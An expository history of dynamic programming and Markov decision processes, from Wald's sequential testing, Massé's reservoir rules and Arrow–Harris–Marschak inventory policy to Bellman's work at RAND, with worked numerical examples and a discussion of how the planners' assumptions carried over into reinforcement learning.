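# How dynamic programming became the theory of reward-maximizing agents

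## What a sequential decision problem is

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a series of choices, each of which affects both the immediate gain and the situation in which the next choice is made. Examples include a shop reordering stock every night and a company deciding when to replace its buses. Dynamic programming solves these problems by working out the later stages first. Statisticians, economists and mathematicians developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, largely for military clients, and the American mathematician Richard Bellman named it around 1950. Organisations came to use the model that developed around the method, the Markov decision process (MDP), to plan how much stock to keep, when to inspect and when to repair.

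In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began using the same mathematics to describe a learning agent, meaning a program or animal that acts on its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. This description is now the usual starting point of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the rewards it experiences. It also appears in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI.

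A method for planning an organisation's decisions became a description of agents, and it kept the planners' assumptions. They had assumed that one number can sum up how well each step went, that these numbers add up over time, and that the decision-maker is separate from the system being managed. These assumptions suited warehouses and machine shops, but it is not obvious that they suit agents in general. Understanding what they amount to requires the definitions.

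### The parts of the model

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) builds the model from five components: a planning horizon, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Time runs in steps. In one of its examples, a retailer's inventory software checks the stock at midnight and decides how much to order from suppliers.

The *state* describes the situation on which the next decision is based, here the stock on the shelves. An *action* is one of the options available in that state. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the system moves to state s′ after the decision-maker takes action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number assigned to that step, and a cost is a negative reward.

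"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a machine breaks down more often as it ages, its age belongs in the state. Many models also assume *stationarity*, which means that the transition probabilities and rewards do not themselves change over time.

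A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Finding one is the planner's task, so it isn't part of the problem's definition. A policy covers every contingency, as in "repair the machine whenever it is worn", unlike a schedule such as "repair the machine in March", which applies whatever the machine's condition. A policy can depend on the whole past or choose actions at random. For the criteria in common use, Puterman and Chan note, planners of finite problems rarely need either, because some policy that depends only on the present state (and, if there is a deadline, on the time left) does as well as any other.

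### Return, value and the Bellman equation

To compare policies one has to turn a stream of rewards into a single figure. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The *effective horizon*, roughly 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps over which rewards still count for much. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process has no end, as long as the rewards are bounded, but it is optional. The main alternative for endless processes is the *average-reward criterion*, under which the planner ranks policies by their long-run reward per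 step.

Transitions are uncertain, so the planner maximizes the *expected* return. If the return is money, the planner is neutral towards risk, indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Puterman and Chan acknowledge that most work on MDPs adopts this neutrality. Rewards also have to be single numbers. Puterman and Chan imagine a fantasy game in which a move earns a sword, a shield and a vial of magic potion. To fit this into the model, the player must put a number on each item and be indifferent between two hauls with equal totals. Neither requirement is much of a constraint for a firm that already keeps its books in dollars.

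The *value function* V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the expected return from each state s under a given policy π. Everything else depends on a simple fact about sums. The return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the *Bellman equation* for a policy:

V<sup>π</sup>(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, π(s)) V<sup>π</sup>(s′)

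In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the states that might come next. For the best attainable value, V(s), the planner picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest:

V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [ r(s, a) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their handbook on the subject, observe that the decision with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one in view of later events. The two terms inside the brackets represent this conflict between immediate profit and later consequences. A planner who knows V can resolve it by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest total, because V already accounts for everything further on. With finitely many states and actions, and γ below 1, exactly one function V satisfies the equation.

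### A machine that wears out

Suppose a workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 0.5. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing a worn machine takes one period, costs 2 and makes it good. The only decision is whether to run or repair a worn machine.

Suppose first that a workshop will close after a known number of periods, with no discounting. *Backward induction* reasons from the last decision to the first, so it starts just before closing. With one period left, there is no time to recover the cost of a repair, so a worn machine should run and earn 4. A good machine earns 10. These two values are all one needs to know about the last period to make the decision before it, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first period.

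| Periods left | Good machine, run | Worn machine, run | Worn machine, repair | Best when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −2 | run |
| 2 | 10 + ½(10) + ½(4) = 17 | 4 + 4 = 8 | −2 + 10 = 8 | either |
| 3 | 10 + ½(17) + ½(8) = 22.5 | 4 + 8 = 12 | −2 + 17 = 15 | repair |

Repairing earns 6 less than running in the current period (−2 against 4), so it is better only if a good machine will be worth over 6 more than a worn one at the start of the next period. With one period remaining after the decision, the difference is exactly 6, so the two actions tie. With two remaining, it is 9, and it stays above 6 over longer horizons, so repairing is always better when two or more periods remain after the decision. The best action for a worn machine therefore depends on how many future periods the planner takes into account.

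Now suppose the workshop never closes and γ = 0.9. For the policy of always repairing a worn machine, the Bellman equation becomes two equations in two unknowns:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 [ 0.5 V(good) + 0.5 V(worn) ]

V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 V(good)

Their solution is 62.8 for a good machine and 54.5 for a worn one. If the workshop never repairs, a worn machine earns 4 every period, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and a good machine is worth 50.9. Repairing is better from either starting point. It is also the best possible policy, because running the worn machine for one period before returning to the repair policy would give 4 + 0.9 × 54.5, or about 53.0, which is less than 54.5. If γ is below 2/3, however, never repairing is better. Under the average-reward criterion, repairing is better because it earns 6 per period instead of 4.

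If a planner can choose for each of thirty periods whether to run or repair the machine when it is worn, there are over a billion possible policies. Backward induction finds the best one with thirty comparisons, which is why the method appealed to people who had to draw up real schedules.

The saving is limited because the planner must still calculate a value for every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. They add that a planner rarely has accurate transition probabilities. Much of the later work on learning responds to these two difficulties.

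### Advising, describing and specifying

People have put models like this one to three quite different uses, and the later history turns on moves between them.

An analyst may use the model to *advise*. The workshop's manager supplies accounts and breakdown records, and the analyst fills in the numbers, solves the equations, and recommends repairing the machine when it is worn. The rewards are estimates of what the firm actually gains and loses. If they are wrong, the advice is bad, and the manager can ignore it. Economists call this use normative. The economist Rust, in a survey of the field, found surprisingly few cases of it.

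The survey *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018) contrasts that scarcity with the method's enormous influence on economics, engineering and artificial intelligence. One of its examples is stock control at a mid-sized steel company, where solving about 9,000 small problems replaces solving a single one that is far too large.

An economist may instead use the model to *describe* the manager's behavior, by looking for the rewards and discount factor that would make the observed choices optimal. The economist claims only that people act as if they had solved Bellman's equations, so the manager need not know them. The two uses are in tension because, as Rust remarks, a manager who already behaves optimally does not need an adviser.

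Rust's own earlier paper, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), is the best-known example of description. In it, he studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The state was the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the choice each month was to keep the engine or replace it. Operations researchers had usually started from known costs and derived the best replacement rule. Rust instead used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to infer the costs that Zurcher seemed to have in mind. For the newer buses, Zurcher acted as though monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 with every 5,000 miles.

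The discount factor was much harder to estimate. A monthly γ of 0.9999 fitted the records better than a γ of 0, but 0.98 fitted about as well as 0.9999. Rust explained that a higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both lead to later replacement, so the two are hard to tell apart in the data. Similarly, a workshop manager who never repairs might have γ = 0.5 and a repair cost of 2, or γ = 0.9 and a repair cost of 6 (counting, say, disruption that the accounts leave out), and nobody could tell which from the manager's conduct alone.

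Even the finding that Zurcher looked ahead at all is less secure than it first appeared. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) notes that the test behind it had a p-value of 0.053, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and reports two types of errors in the original analysis. The evidence for how far ahead Zurcher looked is therefore weak, even though he was a professional with over twenty years' experience making a simple, repeated choice.

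An engineer may use the model to *specify* what a machine is trained to do. The engineer chooses the rewards, rather than estimating them from a firm's accounts or inferring them from somebody's preferences, and training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans and must decide, with its battery high or low, whether to search, wait or go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. This problem has nearly the same structure as the workshop, with recharging in place of repair. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, rather than for winning, might learn to capture them and lose the game.

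A mistake in the numbers therefore does a different kind of damage here, because the controller may act on them without a manager checking its decisions. Suppose an engineer trains a controller for the workshop's machine and gives it one point for every period in which the machine runs. A good machine then earns no more points per period than a worn one, and every repair forfeits a point. The best policy under this specification is never to repair, so a controller that follows it perfectly will never repair the machine.

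These uses are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same. Economists estimating people's choices work with the value of each action in each state, which Rust notes is the same function that one of the main reinforcement-learning methods computes. Textbooks have merged too. *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026) has replaced their earlier planning text. But the claims need different support. The fact that engineers trained a system to maximize some reward tells us how it was specified, while the claim that the trained system pursues reward describes its behaviour and needs evidence of the kind Rust had to gather about Zurcher.

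## Sequential testing and stock control before Bellman, 1943–1951

In the decade before Bellman named dynamic programming, people working for military and state clients solved several sequential problems separately. They worked out when to stop testing a weapon, how much water to release from a dam and when to reorder supplies. The clients wanted rules that their staff could apply.

### Stopping a weapons test early

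The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked for the American armed forces from 1942. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, its first task was to simplify papers on air combat that officers had found too mathematical. W. Allen Wallis directed its research, and its members included the economist Milton Friedman and the mathematician Abraham Wald.

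The problem of early stopping came from Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. In Friedman's account, the Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. A standard test fixed the number of pairs in advance, say 1,000, and declared one design superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them. Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds, and that firing the rest would be wasteful. He wanted a rule, written in advance, for ending the test early. Accounts differ on the weapon. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of anti-aircraft fire against a dive bomber flying straight at the gun.

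Wallis recalled what happened next in a 1950 letter, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes. He and Friedman suspected that a test could be slightly worse than the standard one if run to full length but better overall, because it would often end early. Friedman thought they might never have a bigger idea. Wallis doubted that they could manage the mathematics, so they took it to Wald, who was unenthusiastic. The next day Wald phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

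Factory inspectors already used something similar. In 1929 Dodge and Romig had proposed taking a small sample first and a larger one only if the first was inconclusive. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* notes that Bartky extended this to many stages in 1943 and that others were doing related work in Britain. Wald developed a general test with error rates that the user could choose. The government thought it useful enough to keep secret for a time, and Wald published it in 1945.

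### The sequential probability ratio test

Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a large lot of manufactured items. A good lot has 10 per cent defective items and a bad lot has 30 per cent. The inspector examines items one at a time and wants the chance of rejecting a good lot (α) and the chance of accepting a bad one (β) to be at most 5 per cent each.

After n items, the evidence is summed up by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad, divided by their probability if it is good:

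Λₙ = [ f₁(x₁) f₁(x₂) … f₁(xₙ) ] / [ f₀(x₁) f₀(x₂) … f₀(xₙ) ]

f₁(x) is the probability of result x from a bad lot, and f₀(x) is its probability from a good one. The inspector rejects the lot once Λₙ reaches an upper bound A, accepts it once Λₙ falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise examines another item.

To find A, consider every sequence of results that ends in rejection. Each one is at least A times as probable from a bad lot as from a good one, so the same is true of their combined probability. That combined probability is 1 − β for a bad lot and α for a good one. Hence 1 − β ≥ Aα, which means that A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for sequences that end in acceptance shows that B must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald used these limits as the bounds:

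A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

This is slightly approximate, because the ratio usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. The effect on the error rates is small. In this example neither rate can exceed 5.3 per cent, and their sum cannot exceed 10 per cent.

With both error rates at 5 per cent, A is 19 and B is 1/19. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total, which an inspector can keep on a sheet of paper:

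| Event | Effect on the running total |
|---|---|
| Defective item | add ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 |
| Sound item | subtract 0.25, since ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25 |
| Total reaches ln 19 = 2.94 | stop and reject |
| Total reaches −2.94 | stop and accept |

Three defects in a row bring the total to 3.30 and end the test. Twelve sound items in a row also end it, by bringing the total to −3.02. A defect counts for more than a sound item because defects are three times as likely in a bad lot as in a good one, whereas sound items are common in both.

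A test of fixed size needs 41 items to keep both error rates within 5 per cent, and rejects the lot if 8 or more are defective. The sequential test needs roughly half as many items on average. Each item from a good lot lowers the total by 0.116 on average. For such a lot, the total ends near −2.94 about 95 per cent of the time and near 2.94 the rest, so its average final value is about −2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.116 gives roughly 23 items. A similar calculation for a bad lot gives 17. The true averages are a little higher because the total overshoots the bounds.

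Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, both when the lot is good and when it is bad. A single procedure is rarely best in both cases.

They proved this by assigning a cost to each kind of error, a cost of one unit to each observation, and a prior probability to the lot being bad. For suitable error costs, the sequential probability ratio test has the lowest expected total cost. A rival rule with error rates no higher than the test's has no higher expected error cost. Since its expected total cost cannot be lower than the test's, it must need at least as many observations on average. The argument works even if nearly all the prior probability is on one kind of lot, so the result holds for good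 and bad lots separately. Skibinsky (1963) filled some gaps in the proof in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. For example, Wald and Wolfowitz had given only a circular argument that their cost-minimizing rule always comes to an end.

The theorem covers only the average length of a test, and only at the two defect rates named in advance. It does not cover a lot with 20 per cent defects, and any single test may run long. Wojton and colleagues cite a US military handbook's instruction to budget for the longest test planners would allow, not the expected one. Schuyler's complaint would still apply to much recent American defence testing, which they found makes little use of sequential methods, partly because test plans fix the number of runs early.

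### From error rates to losses

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) left investigators using this test to decide what error rates they could accept. Whether a 5 per cent risk is sensible depends on the cost of an error and the cost of another observation. The next step was to include those costs in the theory.

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated a statistical procedure as a way of choosing what to do. The statistician must eventually take an action, such as accepting or rejecting a lot, without knowing the probability distribution that generates the data and determines how good the action is. Before acting, the statistician can collect data in stages, using earlier results to decide what to observe next. Wald assigned a loss to each wrong final decision and a cost to the observations, and defined a procedure's *risk*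 as the expected sum of the two. Hypothesis testing and estimation became special cases of this decision problem.

Since the risk depends on the unknown truth, one procedure may be better for good lots and another for bad ones. Wald considered two ways to rank them. A *Bayes solution* minimizes the average risk, weighted by prior probabilities for the possible truths. A *minimax solution* minimizes the worst risk, as if an opponent had chosen the truth to do the most damage, which is why Wald connected the problem to John von Neumann's theory of two-person games. The later theory of Markov decision processes mostly followed the Bayes approach of averaging over known probabilities.

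The sequential problem was now a series of choices between stopping and gathering more information at a cost. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterized the best procedure under very general assumptions and gave explicit solutions for problems with two actions and a constant cost per observation.

In the inspector's case, let b be the current probability that the lot is bad. Accepting a bad lot costs L₁, rejecting a good one costs L₀, and each inspection costs c. If no more inspections are possible, the inspector takes the cheaper of the two final actions:

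J₀(b) = min { L₁b, L₀(1 − b) }

If up to n more are possible, there is a third option, which is to pay for one more inspection and continue optimally:

Jₙ(b) = min { L₁b, L₀(1 − b), c + E[ Jₙ₋₁(b′) ] }

Here b′ is the probability that the lot is bad, which the inspector updates by Bayes's rule after the next result. The method is backward induction, as in the workshop example, but with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. The state is the probability b, which summarizes the past inspections.

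Suppose either error costs 100, an inspection costs 1, and b is 0.6. Rejecting the lot immediately has an expected cost of 40. If only one inspection is possible, making it raises the expected cost to 41, because b falls only to 0.54 after a sound item and the inspector will reject the lot whatever the result. If two are possible, an inspector who looks only one step ahead will still reject the lot immediately, but the best plan is to inspect one item, reject the lot if it is defective, and inspect a second item if it is sound. Two sound items lower b to 0.48, which is low enough to accept the lot, and the plan's expected cost is 38.8.

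As the number of possible inspections grows without limit, the solution converges to two fixed thresholds. The inspector accepts the lot when b is low enough, rejects it when b is high enough, and keeps inspecting in between. The odds that the lot is bad equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio Λₙ, so thresholds for b are also thresholds for Λₙ. Minimizing cost therefore gives Wald's test, with the error rates now determined by the losses and the cost of inspection.

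### Water and spare parts

The inspector's choices change only what is known about the lot, whereas a decision in stock control also changes what is physically available later. The French engineer Pierre Massé had worked on a problem of this kind before Wald took up sequential testing. *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) traces Massé's work alongside its American counterpart.

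Massé managed hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees. When France went to war in 1939, coal was scarce, and network operators wanted to burn as little as possible. A reservoir manager had to choose between releasing water to save coal immediately and keeping it to save coal later, without knowing how much rain or snowmelt would arrive or how much power people would need. In early 1940, Massé realized that he needed a policy specifying how much water to release for each month and reservoir level, rather than a fixed timetable.

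If the reservoir holds X at the start of a month, x flows in and the manager releases q, the amount left is Y = X + x − q. Massé's rule, which he presented to the Société de Statistique de Paris in 1944, compares the value of the last unit released, u(q), with the expected future value of the last unit kept, s(Y). If u(q) is higher, the manager should release more, and if it is lower, less. At the best release, where the reservoir's limits allow it, the two are equal:

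u(q) = s(Y)

Finding s is difficult because the value of stored water depends on how well the manager uses it in later months. Massé began at a future date with an assumed value for the remaining water, then worked backwards month by month. The assumption mattered less the further back he went.

Deciding how much water to release was hardest at the end of summer. Three autumns in four were wet, and a full reservoir would then overflow. Suppose a unit of water saves one tonne of coal if released now, but is worth nothing if kept into a wet autumn, because it spills. Keeping it is worthwhile only if it would be worth more than four tonnes in a dry autumn, counting the harm done by power cuts. As the manager releases more, a shortage in a dry autumn becomes more serious and the next unit becomes worth more in the reservoir, until it is better to stop releasing water.

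Ten years after Massé's insight, the US Navy had a similar problem managing its stock. By a 1953 estimate, it kept records on more than three million kinds of item. In the summer of 1950, the Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute. With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they studied a rule that many businesses already used, in which a storekeeper keeps supplies in two bins and reorders when the first is empty. The second bin covers demand until the delivery arrives.

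*Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951) gives an (S, s) rule, under which a buyer whose stock has fallen to s or below orders enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise orders nothing. Klein finds the same reasoning in General Arnold's 1939 plea to aircraft makers for 3,000 planes in operation and 2,000 in reserve, to last until production could catch up. In her reading, S is 5,000 and s is 2,000. S is higher than s because every order has a fixed cost, which makes frequent small orders expensive. Large stocks also cost money to hold, and running out incurs a penalty.

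Arrow, Harris and Marschak allowed demand to vary at random. If y is the stock before ordering and z the stock after it, then z is S when y ≤ s, and y otherwise. With x for the period's demand, the total expected cost of following the rule satisfies

L(y) = ℓ(y) + γ E[ L(max(z − x, 0)) ]

where ℓ(y) is the expected cost in the current period and γ is a discount factor based on the rate of interest. Unused stock carries over into the next period, and the cost of what follows is the same function L. This has the form of the Bellman equation for a given policy. They then looked for the values of S and s that made L smallest, starting from an empty store.

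They suggested numerical methods for finding S and s but did not work through an example. They also compared only two-bin rules, so their calculation could not show whether another kind of rule would be cheaper. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that no other kind of rule would be cheaper for certain kinds of cost.

### A shared method without a general theory

Massé did not know of Wald's work in 1944, and the Americans had not seen Massé's in 1950. They nevertheless made the same assumptions, one of which was that everything that mattered had to be expressed in one unit. Massé used the energy value of coal saved, and the Navy's researchers used money. Storage charges were easy to express in money, but shortages were harder, because no accounts recorded the cost of lacking an aircraft part in a battle. Someone had to choose a figure, which then entered the calculation like any other cost.

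They also took the probabilities as given. Massé could use his colleagues' studies of river flows, and Arrow, Harris and Marschak assumed that the distribution of demand was known. The inspector in the stopping problem learns from experience, but only which of two fully specified kinds of lot is being tested. If neither kind had 50 per cent defects, the rule could not identify a lot that did.

The client chose the objective, and the method was a way to pursue it. Massé stated this openly in 1946, when he wrote that his methods would work under any social system, whoever held the reserves and however they measured utility and cost.

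Each problem still had its own equation, and nobody had yet written a general one for sequential decisions that would cover any set of states and actions. The stopping problem allowed only stopping or continuing, Massé's condition relied on comparing small changes in a quantity of water, and the inventory model began with a rule borrowed from business practice. In a 1957 address that Klein quotes, Arrow credited Massé and Wald with recognizing the underlying principle. He credited Bellman, who had drawn on Wald's work and on Arrow's own, with being the first to see how general it was.

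## Bellman's dynamic programming at RAND, 1949–1957

In the summer of 1949, Richard Bellman was a tenured associate professor at Stanford who hoped to work on number theory. He was spending a second summer as a consultant at RAND, where he asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what the organisation was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. The story comes from Bellman's memoir, which Dreyfus excerpts at length in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

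Paxson later led a study of strategic bombing, and Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, list the study's demands among the main reasons for developing the new theory. Bellman was used to military work. The army had sent him to Los Alamos during the war, and according to MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman*, he later spent a year at Princeton working on hydrogen bomb research. In 1952 he left his post at Stanford and joined RAND permanently.

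The general theory missing from earlier work on sequential decisions grew largely out of a puzzle about gold.

### Two mines and a fragile machine

Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, describe an owner with two gold mines and one machine. Mine A holds x units of gold and mine B holds y. If the owner uses the machine in mine A, then with probability p<sub>A</sub> it extracts a fraction r<sub>A</sub> of the gold there and keeps working. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. Mine B has its own probability p<sub>B</sub> and fraction r<sub>B</sub>. After each success the owner chooses a mine again. The owner aims to extract as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks.

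The state is the pair (x, y). If f(x, y) is the expected amount of gold under the best policy, then f(x, y) is the larger of two quantities:

Work A: p<sub>A</sub> [ r<sub>A</sub>x + f((1 − r<sub>A</sub>)x, y) ]

Work B: p<sub>B</sub> [ r<sub>B</sub>y + f(x, (1 − r<sub>B</sub>)y) ]

In either case, if the machine survives, the owner collects some gold and then faces the same problem with less gold in the ground. Bellman called the resulting equation a functional equation because its unknown is a function rather than a number. The equation has no discount factor, but the survival probability has the same effect, since gold left for later is worth something only if the machine lasts.

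The function f generally has no simple formula. The best policy does. At each stage, the owner should work the mine with the larger value of

p · r · x / (1 − p)

where x is the gold left in that mine. The top of the fraction is the expected gain from the next attempt, and 1 − p is the chance of losing the machine.

Suppose mine A has 100 units, with p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, and mine B has 200 units, with p = 0.7 and r = 0.3. The owner should start at A, even though the next attempt yields 18 units on average there and 42 at B, because the rule gives 18/0.1 = 180 for A and 42/0.3 = 140 for B.

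To see why, compare working A and then B with working B and then A. Either way, if the machine survives both attempts, A has 80 units left and B has 140, and the probability of getting that far is 0.63. Everything after the second attempt is therefore the same, and only the first two gains differ:

A then B: 18 + 0.9 × 42 = 55.8

B then A: 42 + 0.7 × 18 = 54.6

The safer mine should come first because the owner is less likely to have a breakdown there and lose the gold in the other mine. The same comparison with letters in place of numbers gives the rule.

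This settles only the order of two neighbouring attempts, but it also implies that the best plan starts with whichever of A and B has the higher figure. Suppose A has the higher figure and the owner starts at B. Working B lowers B's figure and leaves A's unchanged, so A still has the higher figure when the owner first turns to it. Swapping that visit to A with the visit to B just before it would improve the plan. A plan that never turns to A cannot be best either, because the gold in B eventually runs low.

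| Attempt | Gold left in A | Gold left in B | Figure for A | Figure for B | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 180 | 140 | A |
| 2 | 80 | 200 | 144 | 140 | A |
| 3 | 64 | 200 | 115 | 140 | B |
| 4 | 64 | 140 | 115 | 98 | A |
| 5 | 51.2 | 140 | 92 | 98 | B |

An owner who follows the rule until the machine breaks gets about 105 units on average, while one who always goes for the larger immediate gain gets under 95.

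The rule assumes that the machine will run until it breaks. If the owner could use it only once, B would be better. With two uses, the best plan is to work B twice, which yields 62.6. With three or more, the best plan starts at A. Bellman and Lehman proved that the best policy for a limited number of attempts matches the unlimited rule once that number is large enough.

### What the gold stood for

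Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, traces the gold-mining puzzle to a RAND study in the summer of 1951 that compared bomber types and plans for attacks in several strikes. The fragile mining machine stood for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines for targets, and the gold for the damage done to them. The planners had few bombs and little fissile material, and no market set a price on either. The mining story gave Bellman a version he could publish. His memoir supports this reading, since he writes that the gold-mining equation "arose in multi-strike analysis".

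The puzzle's odd features make sense if the machine represents a bomber. A machine that breaks yields nothing because, as Klein explains, the planners gave a bomber no credit for damage if it was shot down before reaching its target. Only two atomic bombs had ever been used in war, so RAND's staff had to estimate the probabilities from the type of aircraft, the weather, the enemy's geography and other factors. By 1950 they had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations.

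Someone also had to decide what counted as gain. RAND had a section for what it called military worth, which tried to quantify the value of weapons and tactics. Some of its analysts left the lives of American servicemen out of their calculations, and others tried to put a price on them. Klein reports that the Air Force strongly criticized both practices. In the gold-mining equation, losing a bomber matters only because it ends the mining. Planners who wanted the crew to count for anything more had to add a term for it.

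### A third choice

In 1952 two of Bellman's colleagues, Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, found a case in which the rule fails. Klein describes it as a case with three mines. A third mine cannot be enough by itself, however, because Bellman and Lehman showed that the rule remains best for any number of mines, as long as each choice draws on one mine only. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, wrote that the counterexample defeats the rule in "more complicated decision processes". The complication was probably a third choice, such as working both mines at once, which Bellman and Lehman treat as a separate problem. (Bellman's paper also misprints the rule, with 1 − r where 1 − p belongs. In the example above, the misprinted version would wrongly start at B.)

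A simple example shows this kind of failure. Two mines hold 100 units each, and the machine can empty either one with a survival probability of 0.8, or both at once with a survival probability of 0.7. The rule's figure is 80/0.2 = 400 for each single mine and 140/0.3 = 467 for the pair, so an owner following the rule would empty both together and expect 140 units. Emptying one mine and then the other has a higher expected yield of 80 + 0.8 × 80 = 144 units.

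The earlier proof fails because it relied on A's figure staying the same while the owner worked elsewhere. Working both mines at once uses up the gold that made each mine worth working alone. The shortcut therefore no longer works, but the functional equation still gives the right answer because it compares each choice together with everything that follows.

### The principle of optimality

Bellman noticed that he kept using the same step to derive functional equations, and he named that step the *principle of optimality*. In an optimal policy, whatever the initial state and first decision, the remaining decisions must themselves form an optimal policy for the state that the first decision produces.

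The reasoning is that a planner can always replace a bad continuation. Suppose the owner has worked A once, leaving 80 units there and 200 in B, and the rest of the plan is not the best one from that position. Substituting the best one would raise the total, so the original plan cannot have been optimal. The planner therefore needs to compare only first decisions, each followed by the best continuation, and the functional equation expresses this comparison. When his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide intuition.

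The principle does not specify what the state has to include. In the mining problem, the gold already collected is irrelevant to the next decision, because the owner wants the largest expected total and past gold adds the same amount to every option. But if the owner needs 60 units to pay a debt and gold beyond that is worthless, the best decision can depend on the gold already collected, so the running total has to be part of the state. With nothing collected, the best move is to work B, which yields 60 units at once with probability 0.7. With 40 units collected and the same amounts in the ground, the best move is to work A, which yields the 20 still needed with probability 0.9.

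Bellman and Lehman worked out when a planner can ignore the gold already mined. They replaced the amount of gold z with a utility φ(z) and asked which functions φ would make the dividing line between the two choices independent of that gold, whatever the probabilities. If φ is continuous, it must be either linear, as in the original problem, or exponential. With any other attitude to risk, the planner must keep track of the total mined so far, but can forget the rest of the past. A model that adds up rewards and maximizes their expected sum is simple partly because it rules out preferences like the debtor's.

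### Policies instead of schedules

Mathematicians before Bellman would have treated the plan as a list of decisions and searched for the best list. Bellman objected in his 1954 paper that this approach demands too much information. A policy is enough, because nobody needs to know today what to do at a much later stage.

In the original gold-mining problem, a fixed list would work as well as a policy. The only chance event is a breakdown, after which there is nothing left to decide, so the owner could write down A, A, B, A, B in advance. Bellman and Lehman also allowed for a machine that sometimes comes back empty but undamaged. If both visits to A produced nothing, an owner following the list would still move on to B at the third attempt, while one following a policy would go back to A, because it still had all its gold and therefore the higher figure.

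Engineers already built devices that worked this way, and called the method feedback control. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the room is cold, whatever the time. Bellman was slow to see the connection because he had developed his theory for problems involving chance, and had not thought of applying it to machines whose behaviour is fully predictable. For those, he and his colleagues used the calculus of variations, an eighteenth-century technique for finding the best entire curve, such as a vehicle's path from start to finish. One of their problems was to bring a disturbed system back to equilibrium as fast as possible with a limited force. Bellman filled hundreds of pages with these calculations and found that a small change in a problem could completely alter its solution.

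Bellman eventually concluded that the answer to a control problem should be a policy, which specifies an action for each region of the state space and each amount of time left. He called this "the mathematicization of the basic engineering concept of 'feedback control'" and admitted that he should have seen it several years earlier. Klein reproduces a drawing in which Bellman used the pursuit of a rabbit to show how following a policy differs from fixing a course in advance. One pursuer calculates the whole curve of the chase beforehand, while the other looks up from time to time and heads for where the rabbit is. The two methods are equivalent if the rabbit runs in a straight line at a known speed, but the second pursuer is more likely to catch it if it may swerve.

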